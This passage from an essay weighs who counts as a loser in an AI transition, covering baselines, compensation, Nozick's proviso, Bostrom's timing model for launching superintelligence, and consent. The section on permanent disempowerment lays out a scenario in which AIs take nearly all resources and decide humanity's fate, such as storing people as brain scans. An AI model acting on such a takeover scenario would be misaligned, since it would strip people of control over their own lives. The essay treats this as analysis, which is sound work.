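| Over one's own life | Yes | Her bank, landlord and doctor all follow one AI system's advice, and she can't appeal |
| A vote in shared decisions | No | Millions of new voters join the electorate |
| A share of resources nobody owns yet, such as those in space | No, if the resources are limited | Someone else claims them first |
| Power over other people | No, because it reduces their control over their own lives | Her servants get a basic income and quit |

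If people could keep only one of these, most would probably choose control over their own lives. As Bostrom and colleagues observed, most of us prefer guaranteed power over our own life to a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so this preference suggests that additional power, like additional money, is worth less to people the more they already have. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a wide distribution of power is desirable, at least enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights.

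People can keep their votes and still lose political influence. Bostrom and colleagues consider digital minds, which are software with a mental life that matters morally. If a country with a million human voters gives one digital mind the vote, and copying doubles the number of digital minds twenty times, there will be 1,048,576 of them. The humans will keep all their rights but become a minority. To prevent this, the country would have to deny some persons an equal vote or restrict the creation of new ones. Otherwise, political power would go to whoever could afford the most copies. The country could limit votes by making newcomers share the votes of whoever created them. This would protect the humans' share, but if the rule applied to children too, a couple with four children would have two votes among six people.

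### Shares that add up to one

Three siblings own a company worth $1 million. The eldest has 60 percent, the middle one 30 and the youngest 10. The company adopts AI and its value rises to $100 million. After some share deals, the eldest has 40 percent and the others have 30 each. The eldest's holding has grown from $600,000 to $40 million, but he has lost his majority.

As with the two parties in Drexler's model, one share can rise only if another falls. Here the eldest loses 20 points, the middle sibling's share is unchanged and the youngest gains 20. If present shares are the baseline, any change in them makes someone a loser.

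Power can also change more than the shares do. With 60 percent, the eldest won every vote, and his siblings' 40 percent could not affect the result. With 40, 30 and 30, any two of them can outvote the third, so all three have the same power. The eldest gave up a third of his shares and went from all the power to a third of it.

Now suppose their mother had left the company to them in equal parts, and the eldest got his 60 percent by hiding her will. His rightful share is a third. At 40 percent he has 6.7 points more than that, so he has lost nothing he was owed. The other two, at 30 percent each, are still 3.3 points short. For several possible outcomes, the next table adds up the losses of everyone below each baseline.

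| Shares afterwards (eldest, middle, youngest) | Total loss from present shares | Total shortfall from a third each |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 (no change) | 0 | 26.7 |
| 90, 8, 2 (concentration) | 30 | 56.7 |
| 10, 30, 60 (permutation) | 50 | 26.7 |
| 2, 8, 90 (both) | 80 | 56.7 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 20 | 6.7 |
| A third each | 26.7 | 0 |

The labels in brackets are Bostrom and colleagues' terms. In extreme concentration, one nation, organisation or person would own and control everything. In extreme permutation, we couldn't predict a person's future rank from their present one, or the ranks would even reverse. Bostrom and colleagues don't predict either outcome, but they think extreme versions are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times. The first developer of superintelligence might get so far ahead that it could decide the whole future. Today a dictator also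 needs soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to obey, but automated police and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or even of the elite.

They therefore recommend continuity, which means keeping enough order for people's agreements to hold and avoiding unnecessary concentration and permutation. This should appeal to people who think sudden shifts of power break a social contract, and to anyone who expects to lose from them. It appeals less to people who have little power now. If everyone put their name in an urn and swapped places with whoever they drew, the poor would gain on average and the rich would lose. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and don't want a few of the poor to swap places with the rich. In the table, permutation creates a large loss relative to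 present shares, but the shortfall from equal shares stays at 26.7 because the youngest has taken the eldest's place.

### Taking what nobody owns

Unlike the siblings, who could look at their mother's will, we have no document that says who should get the asteroids. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought people could make unowned things their own by working on them, as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. Robert Nozick adapted this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his version, someone may take a thing if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone. If the taking harms people in one way, the taker can compensate them in another.

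*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (Cohen 1986) describes a man who fences off a public beach and charges a dollar a day. He picks up the litter every night, and everyone would rather pay for the clean beach than use the old one for free, so nobody has a complaint under Nozick's proviso. A company could also satisfy the proviso by claiming the asteroid belt and sending everyone $100 a year, because hardly anybody benefits from the asteroid belt now.

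The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that Nozick never carefully specifies his baseline, but that it is low and measures people's overall welfare. It might be how well off a person would have been if all natural resources had stayed open to everyone. By that standard, almost anyone in a modern economy has gained. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes this reading from a stricter one, which compares people's situation with a world where only the particular piece of property is missing. If several countries were about to mine the asteroids and share the proceeds, a company's claim to the asteroids would pass the first test but might fail the second. Nozick sometimes compares whole systems of property, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* considers inappropriate for a theory that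 judges individual acts.

The low baseline is especially harsh for people whose work machines can do. According to Cohen, Nozick would say that people who own no property and whose labour nobody wants to buy might die as a result, but that they would have died in a world without property anyway.

Cohen's main objection is that Nozick considers only one alternative. In Cohen's example, two people, A and B, live off the same open land until A takes all of it and employs B. The numbers below, in bushels of wheat, are made up to fit the example.

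| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| The land stays open | 10 | 10 |
| A takes the land | 15 | 11 |
| B takes it and organises the work as well as A | 11 | 15 |
| B takes it and organises the work better than A | 17 | 13 |

Nozick's proviso lets A take the land, because B gets 11 instead of 10. But B could have taken it instead, and may have held back only out of consideration for A. Cohen calls this "first come, first served". The proviso would protect A's claim even in the last case, where both would get more if B had the land. It would also protect A if B worked out the better method and A kept most of the extra wheat. Similarly, an AI company that reached the asteroids first could keep them from a rival that would have used them better and made everyone richer.

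Counting only B's wheat also leaves out that B now takes orders from A. Cohen finds it extraordinary that libertarians, who claim to care about autonomy, tend to ignore this. Nozick could answer that B still owns herself, and self-ownership is the basis of his theory. But Cohen (1985) notes in *Nozick on Appropriation* that by this standard a worker who has to sell her labour every day is free, because only someone who owns her labour can sell it. That kind of freedom would not help the farmer much if the company flooded his valley.

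Nozick also assumes that the land belongs to nobody at the start. Cohen replies that it could equally belong to everyone jointly, like a house that two people own together. One of them can't wall off a third of the house without the other's agreement, even if the rest is worth more than the other's share of the whole. If A and B own the land jointly, B can refuse to let A take it, even though she would gain. She might then bargain for 3 of the 6 extra bushels that A's plan produces, instead of 1. If humanity jointly owned the asteroids, people could likewise refuse the company's $100 and hold out for more.

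But as Cohen recognises, joint ownership would leave people without control over their own lives. They can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, and they would need everyone else's permission to use it. A herder would need permission from eight billion people to graze a goat. Dividing the world into equal parts avoids this, but Cohen argues that differences in talent and luck would soon make people unequal again.

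He doesn't think adding more alternatives can fix Nozick's test. Under any economic system, some people would have done better under another reasonable one, so every system would fail. One replacement he discusses is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. A system meets it if its worst-off people are at least as well off as the worst-off people would be under any alternative, even if they would be different people. An AI company that passed this test could tell the poorest people that any other arrangement would have left somebody at least as poor as they are.

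### Living well without power

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if developers stay on their present course and build AGI soon, AIs will likely take nearly everything while humanity still lives very well. The AIs would need only a little goodwill, because keeping people healthy and happy would take almost none of their resources. Humans would probably spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were easy and safe. Better technology could cure most other ills, but it couldn't create more matter, so humanity's small share of the universe is the one deprivation the AIs could not fix without a large sacrifice.

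The essay estimates that humanity could reach about four billion galaxies, or roughly half a galaxy for each person alive today. If humanity kept only the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars, each person's share would be about a dozen stars. That is far more wealth than anyone has ever had, but humanity would have only one four-billionth of the galaxies it could have reached. Nobody would have lost relative to today's income, but everyone would have lost almost everything relative to an equal claim to the reachable universe.

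The essay argues that people who owned only twelve stars each would still lose something, even if it is hard to feel sorry for them. They would have too little matter and energy to ever grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when resources began to run out, they would also have to shrink or die sooner. Someone who wants an ordinary life and good company may not care much about these losses, but others born in the next billion years might.

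A more immediate worry is that people without power can't be sure of keeping what they have. One commenter on the essay calls the arrangement a fragile equilibrium, because if the AIs valued humans slightly less, humanity could die out. Another compares leaving the Earth its sunlight to a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, and points out that billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. Defenders of the essay answer that people pay to protect endangered species, and that an equally small effort by AIs would be enough to save humanity. But people would still have no say in how the AIs saved them. The AIs might, for example, store everyone as brain scans and wake them up later.

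### Can goods make up for lost control?

People often exchange control for goods. A waiter follows orders eight hours a day for a wage. A company founder sells most of her shares and accepts that the new owners may fire her. The engineer in Dubai gave up a vote where he lives for better pay. If they chose freely and are glad they did, the goods have made up for the control they gave up. A single vote seems especially easy to compensate for, because in an electorate of 8.3 billion it would almost never change the result, so selling it for $100 might be sensible.

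But if everyone sold, the buyer would get control of the world for $830 billion. That is about an hour's output for a world producing $6.6 quadrillion a year, the level at which a $40,000 grant for everyone would cost 5 percent of output. Each sale makes sense on its own, but together they leave 8.3 billion people with $100 each and no way to vote themselves more. Someone who sells her vote for a yearly income has the same problem. If the buyer stops paying, she no longer has a vote with which to object, whereas the waiter can at least look for another restaurant.

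It may be impossible to compensate people for losing some kinds of control. Nozick thought people should usually get someone's consent before infringing her rights. He allowed compensation to replace consent in some cases, but he accepted that nothing could compensate for some injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives killing, maiming and lifelong enslavement as examples.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes a similar point in terms of welfare economics. The second welfare theorem holds that, under certain assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets, so it could deal with fairness through payments alone. Perrier adds rights to the model and calls a right non-fungible if no change in the goods a person has could exactly make up for a change in that right. If a good outcome depends on such a right,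 prices and payments can't bring it about, so some institution has to assign and protect the right directly. For example, if the law lets an AI system overrule a patient about her own treatment, she couldn't buy the final say even if the government gave her a million dollars, so the government would have to change the law.

The proof is short because the definition already contains most of the argument. Money lets the patient buy more goods, but the right isn't for sale, and by assumption nothing that is for sale can replace it. Perrier doesn't show that anyone has such a right. The patient may say that no amount would be enough and then accept $5 million. The nurse wanted several times as much to give up her vocation as she would have paid to keep it, but she was still willing to give it up for money. People who think goods can always replace control can therefore accept the theorem and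 say it applies to nobody.

The patient's acceptance of the money would be good evidence that it was enough only if nobody had manipulated her. Perrier notes that even the right payments can fail to produce the intended outcome if someone changes what people want after the payments arrive but before they trade. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that where such systems exist, a person's consent might count only if she had her own qualified AI adviser. Because it is risky to rely on acceptance as proof, a cautious government could protect everyone's control over their own lives, along with enough votes to defend it, and let people trade the rest.

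### People who want power over others

A man believes that nobody should be allowed to leave his religion. His neighbour wants to leave it. If they both have a claim to get what they want, one of them must lose, even if everyone becomes a thousand times richer. The world's 8.3 billion people certainly include pairs like this, so it may seem that no transition could leave everyone content.

Money might satisfy some of these people. Suppose ten neighbours are sharing 20 new units of wealth, and one of them resents the others so much that each unit another neighbour gets bothers him as much as losing a unit himself. If the other nine get one each, he needs more than nine to come out ahead, and the remaining eleven would be enough. Everyone would then be better off, but he would get more than half of the new wealth because he is spiteful. Moreover, the man who objects to people leaving his religion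 may refuse any amount.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the difficulty can arise without fanatics. A prude and his less inhibited friend have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt his friend. The friend would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making the prude read it even more. If each decides only for himself, the friend reads it, but both would prefer that the prude read it. Letting people run their own lives can therefore lead to an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another one.

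The best reply is that wanting power over someone doesn't give anyone a claim to it. The religious man has a claim to practise his religion, and he keeps that claim when his neighbour leaves. He may be miserable, but like the eldest sibling, he has lost nothing he was owed. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* (1859), comparing such a demand to a thief's desire for a purse, which doesn't count equally with the owner's desire to keep it.

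A baseline that ignores this distinction can give spiteful people enormous power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligence should do whatever people would agree on if they knew more and had thought longer. One suggested way to find an agreement is to let delegates bargain, with the threat that if they fail, one person chosen at random will become dictator. In a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger in this. Suppose a wonderful future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, having nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If 1 percent of people would create hell for everyone else, then the random dictator is worth at most this much to the ordinary person:

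0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

He would rather have nothing than take that risk, so the 1 percent can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a baseline. If the rules stopped any dictator from harming people, the worst he could get would be nothing. The random dictator could then be worth as much as 0.99 to him, so he would have no reason to accept the 1 percent's demand.

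It isn't always clear which demands are for power over others. Every vote is partly about how other people must live. A farmer who wants to stop a company from flooding his valley wants to limit what the company does with its machines, but his claim seems valid because his home would be under water. Parents who want their children to grow up speaking Welsh are also asking for power over someone, and many people think they are entitled to it. Anyone who uses control as the baseline has to say which decisions belong to one person and which to everybody.

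### Paying people as members

Some schemes would pay people because they belong to a group, such as humanity, the citizens of a country or the shareholders of a company. A translator, for example, wouldn't need to prove that she had lost anything because of AI. These schemes differ in how much control they give people.

"The Windfall Clause," a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. If a company promised 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world output, and its profits were 2 percent of this year's output of $126.3 trillion, it would owe about $253 billion, or $30 per person worldwide. If the world instead produced $6.6 quadrillion and the company's profits were half of that, everyone could get about $78,000 a year, but the company would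 still keep 40 percent of world output. The clause would make people rich without giving them a vote in the company, which could use its 40 percent to decide a great deal about their future.

Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would build AGI under the rules of their host country, and people, firms and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. Bostrom compares this with a government programme like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. Ordinary shares come with votes, although some companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, also sell shares without them. The scheme can therefore give people a say as well as money, but they have to buy the shares. If the translator puts $1,000 into a company worth $1 trillion and the price rises 50-fold, she will have $50,000 and one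 billionth of the votes. The farmer, who earns $2,000 a year, could hardly afford any shares unless his government bought some for him.

Public wealth funds would buy the shares on behalf of everyone in a country. Alaska's fund, started decades ago with oil money, pays residents a yearly dividend from its investments. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a national fund for the United States. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published that October, listed national funds with stakes in AI among the policies a government might need if AI changed the economy quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a fund that would give every American citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth from AI.

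| Scheme | Who would benefit | What money they would get | What say they would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Potentially everyone in the world | A share of profits above a very high threshold | None in the company |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Votes in proportion to their shares, if the shares carry votes |
| Public wealth fund | Citizens or residents of one country | Dividends, or public spending paid for by the fund | Indirect, through the government that runs the fund |

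A farmer in Malawi would get neither money nor a say from an American fund. Even Americans might get money but no say. When the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it also agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A fund could let citizens direct its votes, as some investment firms already let their customers do, but their say would depend on how much the fund owned. As with the three siblings, money rises gradually with the size of a holding, while control can change all at once. If a fund increased its stake in an AI company from 49 to 51 percent, its dividends would rise by only about 4 percent, but the citizens directing its votes could outvote all the other shareholders combined.

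## Losses when the transition might end in catastrophe

The five-person case assumed that everybody survives the transition, but dividends and votes are worth nothing to people it kills. Without that assumption, the same person can gain by one way of judging and lose by another, even if the baseline stays the same.

Suppose a woman has one year to live, and an operation would give her a 90 percent chance of living 20 years and a 10 percent chance of dying in surgery. The operation is a gain ex ante, judged by her prospects before the outcome is known, because it raises her life expectancy from one year to 18. Her gain or loss ex post depends on what happens to her: she gains 19 years if the operation works and loses one if it doesn't.

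Compensation usually comes ex post, as when a court makes a factory pay for crops its smoke has ruined. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Launching it could be a Pareto improvement ex ante, by raising everyone's life expectancy, and still make everyone a loser ex post. Judging the launch ex ante requires an estimate of the risk. A company that puts the risk at 1 percent and a critic who puts it at 99 percent may disagree about whether the launch benefits the same person, and a single success would not prove the company's estimate right.

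### Forty years or 1,400

The fullest ex ante case for launching comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and prefers to compare superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal condition, because some 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when:

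(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The limit depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent. If ordinary medicine would give people 200 years on the no-AGI path, the limit would be 86 percent.

Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, so in later versions of the model he lets each additional year count for less than the one before. If we add to the simple model the typical degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics, the limit falls only from 97 to 93 percent.

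A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer, though people will die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for life expectancy with a launch after t years is, in slightly different notation:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt)) / m + e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

Here m is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 for the average person, and p(t) is the risk at the time of launch. The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400.

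The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best delay is usually short. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If it starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years. But if it starts at 50 percent and falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting achieves so little that launching at once gives the highest life expectancy, with even odds of killing everybody. (One entry is wrong. For a risk of 95 percent that falls by a hundredth each year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

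Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, so he favours moving quickly until AGI is possible, then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. But he states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It counts only people who already exist, and a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects. When a reader took the simple model to mean that a 97 percent risk of catastrophe is acceptable, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that developing superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks up to that level.

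### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds these disclaimers too convenient. He complains that Bostrom can publish an argument for hurrying and then, if challenged, say that he was only working out what follows from one perspective. Bostrom described his aims in much the same way on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper. He does not think that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one and so is worth studying separately.

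A commenter in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who don't exist yet. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

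That answer is convincing, and even a modest concern for later generations changes the best launch date a lot. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, someone who cares only about her own years would do best to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32 percent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent.

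The researcher Jan Kulveit criticised the model for ignoring what existing people may want besides years of good life, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider love for one's family. He expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He left the wish for the world not to end to a possible later paper. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, but he cites no survey.

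The simple model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A forum commenter pointed out that a failed or misused superintelligence might instead keep people in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the 97 percent limit would fall to 49 percent.

### Now, or in ten years

The comparison so far has mostly been between launching and never launching. As with the translator's loss, the result can change if the alternative is a later launch. Suppose developers can launch now with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, or in ten years with a 5 percent risk. The table uses Bostrom's formula and assumes 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. Until the launch, it assumes a constant death rate set to match the years each person has left.

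| Years left without superintelligence | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched in ten years | Effect of launching now instead of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,120 | 1,162 | Loses 42 |
| 40 | 1,120 | 1,045 | Gains 75 |
| 5 | 1,120 | 184 | Gains 936 |

The person with 5 years left gains so much from an early launch because she has only a 14 percent chance of surviving the wait. Everyone in the table gains from launching now compared with never launching, but the youngest person loses compared with waiting. A company that says its launch improves everyone's prospects and a student who says it worsens hers could both be right if the company is comparing the launch with never launching and the student is comparing it with waiting.

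The old person's gain is 22 times the young person's loss, so launching now would increase total expected years even if there were twenty young people for every old one. But any compensation is only hypothetical, and the old cannot give the young any of their years.

They would also disagree about the best date. If the risk fell at a steady rate from 20 to 5 percent over the ten years, the best date under the formula would be now for the person with 5 years left, about two years from now for the person with 40, and about six years from now for the person with 70.

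A constant death rate simplifies the arithmetic but exaggerates how much people lose by waiting. For people with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, it implies that 2.5 percent die each year. The actual rate is lower because most people die late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a better than 99 percent chance of surviving ten years. Waiting would give her about 1,330 expected years, so she would lose about 210 if the launch happened now, rather than the 42 implied by a constant death rate.

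On these numbers, waiting reduces a person's life expectancy only if her chance of dying within ten years is more than about one in six, which is roughly the risk for Americans in their mid-sixties. With realistic death rates, most people alive would lose from launching now instead of in ten years. This assumes that ten years of work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 5. If it cut the risk only to 19 percent, the 20-year-old would do about equally well either way, and a 50-year-old would do better with an immediate launch.

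### Old and young, poor and rich

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Those who are badly off have less to lose if the launch fails, and the old and sick may not live to see a later one. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, someone whose life would be no better after the launch would gain ex ante at any risk of catastrophe below 33 percent, while someone whose life would be ten times as good would gain at any risk below 93 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, a contented surgeon would therefore lose ex ante, while a hungry farmer would gain.

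Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so they have less reason to want a delay. Their populations are younger, but their much shorter life expectancy more than offsets this.

The old are less obviously badly off, because an 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, but there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years, so years already lived are a poor measure of how fortunate someone is.

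Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about seventy and further years add little. On that view, the young have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old, and the best date would be significantly later. He rejects it because people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their time highly. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health, more than two-thirds said they would give up a month at most.

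The argument that the poor should want an early launch assumes that they will get the treatments. Bostrom leaves aside how the gains would be divided, for example between the country that leads in AI and everyone else. A farmer with 40 years left who faces a 20 percent risk and gets nothing from a success has 32 expected years instead of 40. He loses ex ante, however many centuries of life the launch might give the company's owners.

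### Paying people for a risk

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If developers launch a superintelligence, she bears the same risk of death as the developers, so Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. Compensating for risk matters most when nobody could compensate people for the harm itself, for example because they would be dead. They therefore recommend that everyone alive at the transition should get some share of the benefit.

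The smallest adequate share follows from the same reasoning as the 97 percent limit. Let V be the value of what the girl stakes, the life she would otherwise have, and W the value of what she has if the launch succeeds. With probability p she dies and gets nothing. She is no worse off ex ante if:

(1 − p) × W ≥ V, and therefore W ≥ V / (1 − p)

If she has 70 years left and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a successful transition has to give her the equivalent of at least 87.5 years of her present life for her to avoid an expected loss. Treatments that let her live for 1,400 years would be worth far more than that. If they never reach her village, she needs other benefits worth 17.5 years on top of the 70 she already has.

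Suppose a life is worth V = $10 million, a round figure close to those that American regulators use. If a person has a probability p of dying in the transition, the payment that compensates her for that risk, made only if she survives, is V / (1 − p) − V.

| Risk of death | Value she must have on success | Payment if V is $10 million | Years of a $40,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 V | $526,000 | 13 |
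| 20 percent | 1.25 V | $2.5 million | 63 |
| 50 percent | 2 V | $10 million | 250 |

A guaranteed income of $40,000 a year would therefore take 63 years to compensate her for a 20 percent risk, not counting anything else she might lose. A government could greatly reduce the amount owed by valuing her life at what her family could pay to protect it, but then her poverty would be a reason to expose her to more risk. Measuring her possible loss in years of life avoids this problem.

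Paying people before the launch would be better for them, because they could enjoy the money even if the launch later killed them. But at a 20 percent risk of death, each person would need $2 million in advance. Paying 8.3 billion people that much would take more than a hundred times what the world now produces in a year, so most of the payment has to wait until the launch succeeds. By then the developers may be too powerful for anyone to make them pay.

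The formula gives only a minimum. At a 50 percent risk, it requires success to double the value of her life, a coin flip that Bostrom thinks few people would accept. With the risk aversion he takes from health economics, she would need about 2.6 times as many years rather than twice as many.

The girl's stake also depends on the baseline. It is 70 years compared with never launching, and the 1,162 years in the earlier table compared with launching in ten years at a 5 percent risk. If the early launch carries a 20 percent risk, its success must give her the equivalent of 1,453 years to make up for that larger stake. A successful early launch that gives her 1,400 years would leave her about 53 short. Under the ten-year baseline, anyone who gains from launching early therefore owes her something on top of the treatments.

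Bostrom and colleagues warn that a careless version of the principle could discourage useful experiments. A company that has to pay for every risk it creates, but gets no credit for the benefits it brings to others, may have worse incentives than one that neither pays for the risks nor gets credit for the benefits. This is a good reason not to charge a start-up for every remote danger, but a much weaker reason not to charge a company for a launch with a 20 percent risk of killing everyone.

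### Why an expected gain is not consent

A defender of ex ante judgement can say that any rule about risk will turn out badly for someone, so the fair way to judge it is by everyone's prospects before they know who that will be. Speeding ambulances kill a few pedestrians, but a pedestrian who might one day need an ambulance is safer in a city that lets them speed. Bostrom and colleagues use a similar idea, adapted from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Nobody knows yet who will build advanced AI, or when or where, so most people would benefit from agreeing now to share the gains, as they would from the insurance against innovation that Korinek and Stiglitz imagine.

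This is a strong argument for sharing the gains, but it doesn't follow that people would agree to take the risk. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off rather than gamble on averages. People also already know whether they are old or young, so they don't need to guess who would gain from waiting.

Everyone's prospects can also improve when hardly anyone will benefit. Suppose a launch has a 20 percent risk of killing everybody, and if it succeeds, a lottery gives the life-extending treatment to one person in a hundred. The launch raises the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left to 42.9 years, so everyone gains ex ante. But even if it succeeds, 99 people in a hundred will have risked their lives without gaining any extra years.

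A forum commenter raised a similar objection with Bostrom. The variable p could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills, in which case the simple model would approve of killing 97 percent of people, chosen at random, as long as the other 3 percent got more than 1,400 years of life. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be different from letting technology progress. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, and that some people care about outcomes too. His reply helps explain what is wrong with the lottery, but it also gives a reason not to judge a launch by expected years alone.

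Even if everyone would gain from the transition both ex ante and ex post, that gives them a reason to consent but doesn't mean they have consented. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would greatly improve her chance of survival, and her doctor is then not allowed to give it to her. The comparison with surgery is weak on this point, because one patient's decision to have an operation doesn't force other patients to have one, whereas a transition to superintelligence would affect everyone.

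Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he might consider too much, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches. Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that one can study the effects of a choice without deciding who should make it. A patient, he said, presumably makes the final decision about her own surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means a company can't use the result as permission.

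A majority vote would give people a say as a group, but it would not show that those who voted no had consented. It could also leave out many of the people with the most at stake. At the realistic death rates above, children lose the most expected years of life if developers launch at a 20 percent risk instead of waiting until it falls to 5 percent, and children like the girl in Azerbaijan are too young to vote.

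## Choosing a baseline and checking a claim that nobody loses

A government that counts only voters when it looks for losers will miss the girl in Azerbaijan whatever baseline it uses, because it has already decided whose losses count. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists what anyone should settle before valuing an outcome, including the beneficiaries, the kinds of benefit, the baseline, the time horizon, the rule for distribution and the thresholds below which nobody should fall. Ruan offers no equation because one could conceal these choices.

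### Eight questions

Someone who hears that nobody will lose from the transition can check the claim by asking these questions in order:

1. Whose losses count?
2. In what currency do we measure them (money, years of life, control)?
3. At what date do we take the baseline, and at what date the outcome?
4. What is the comparison for?
5. Which baseline fits that purpose?
6. Who loses by that baseline, and how much?
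7. Would another plausible baseline reverse the verdict?
8. What makes sure that the losers get their money?

Suppose a port replaces 400 dockers with machines, promises each of them $60,000 a year until retirement, and announces that nobody has lost. The dockers earned $70,000 two years ago and $60,000 last year, after the port cut their overtime to prepare for the machines. Their union contract promised them $65,000 from next year. Without the machines, ships would have moved to a cheaper port and the dockers' pay would have fallen to $50,000.

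The port's claim is true if last year's pay is the baseline. If the baseline is pay in the year before, the dockers lose $10,000 each, or $4 million a year between them. They lose $5,000 each compared with the contract, and gain $10,000 each compared with a port with no machines. The claim also leaves out the woman who sold them breakfast at the gate, whose income has fallen from $30,000 to $5,000. The dockers have also lost the power to close the port by going on strike, and comparing pay doesn't capture that loss of control.

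The second question is harder to answer if money can't make up for every loss. Ruan argues that below certain thresholds, gains of one kind can't offset losses of another. If the machines poisoned the town's water, the port would have to report the damage to people's health separately, however much it paid them. People who think enough money can replace anything would set no thresholds, and those who want thresholds still have to agree on where to put them. Reporting the losses separately at least lets readers add them up in their own way.

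### Matching the baseline to the purpose

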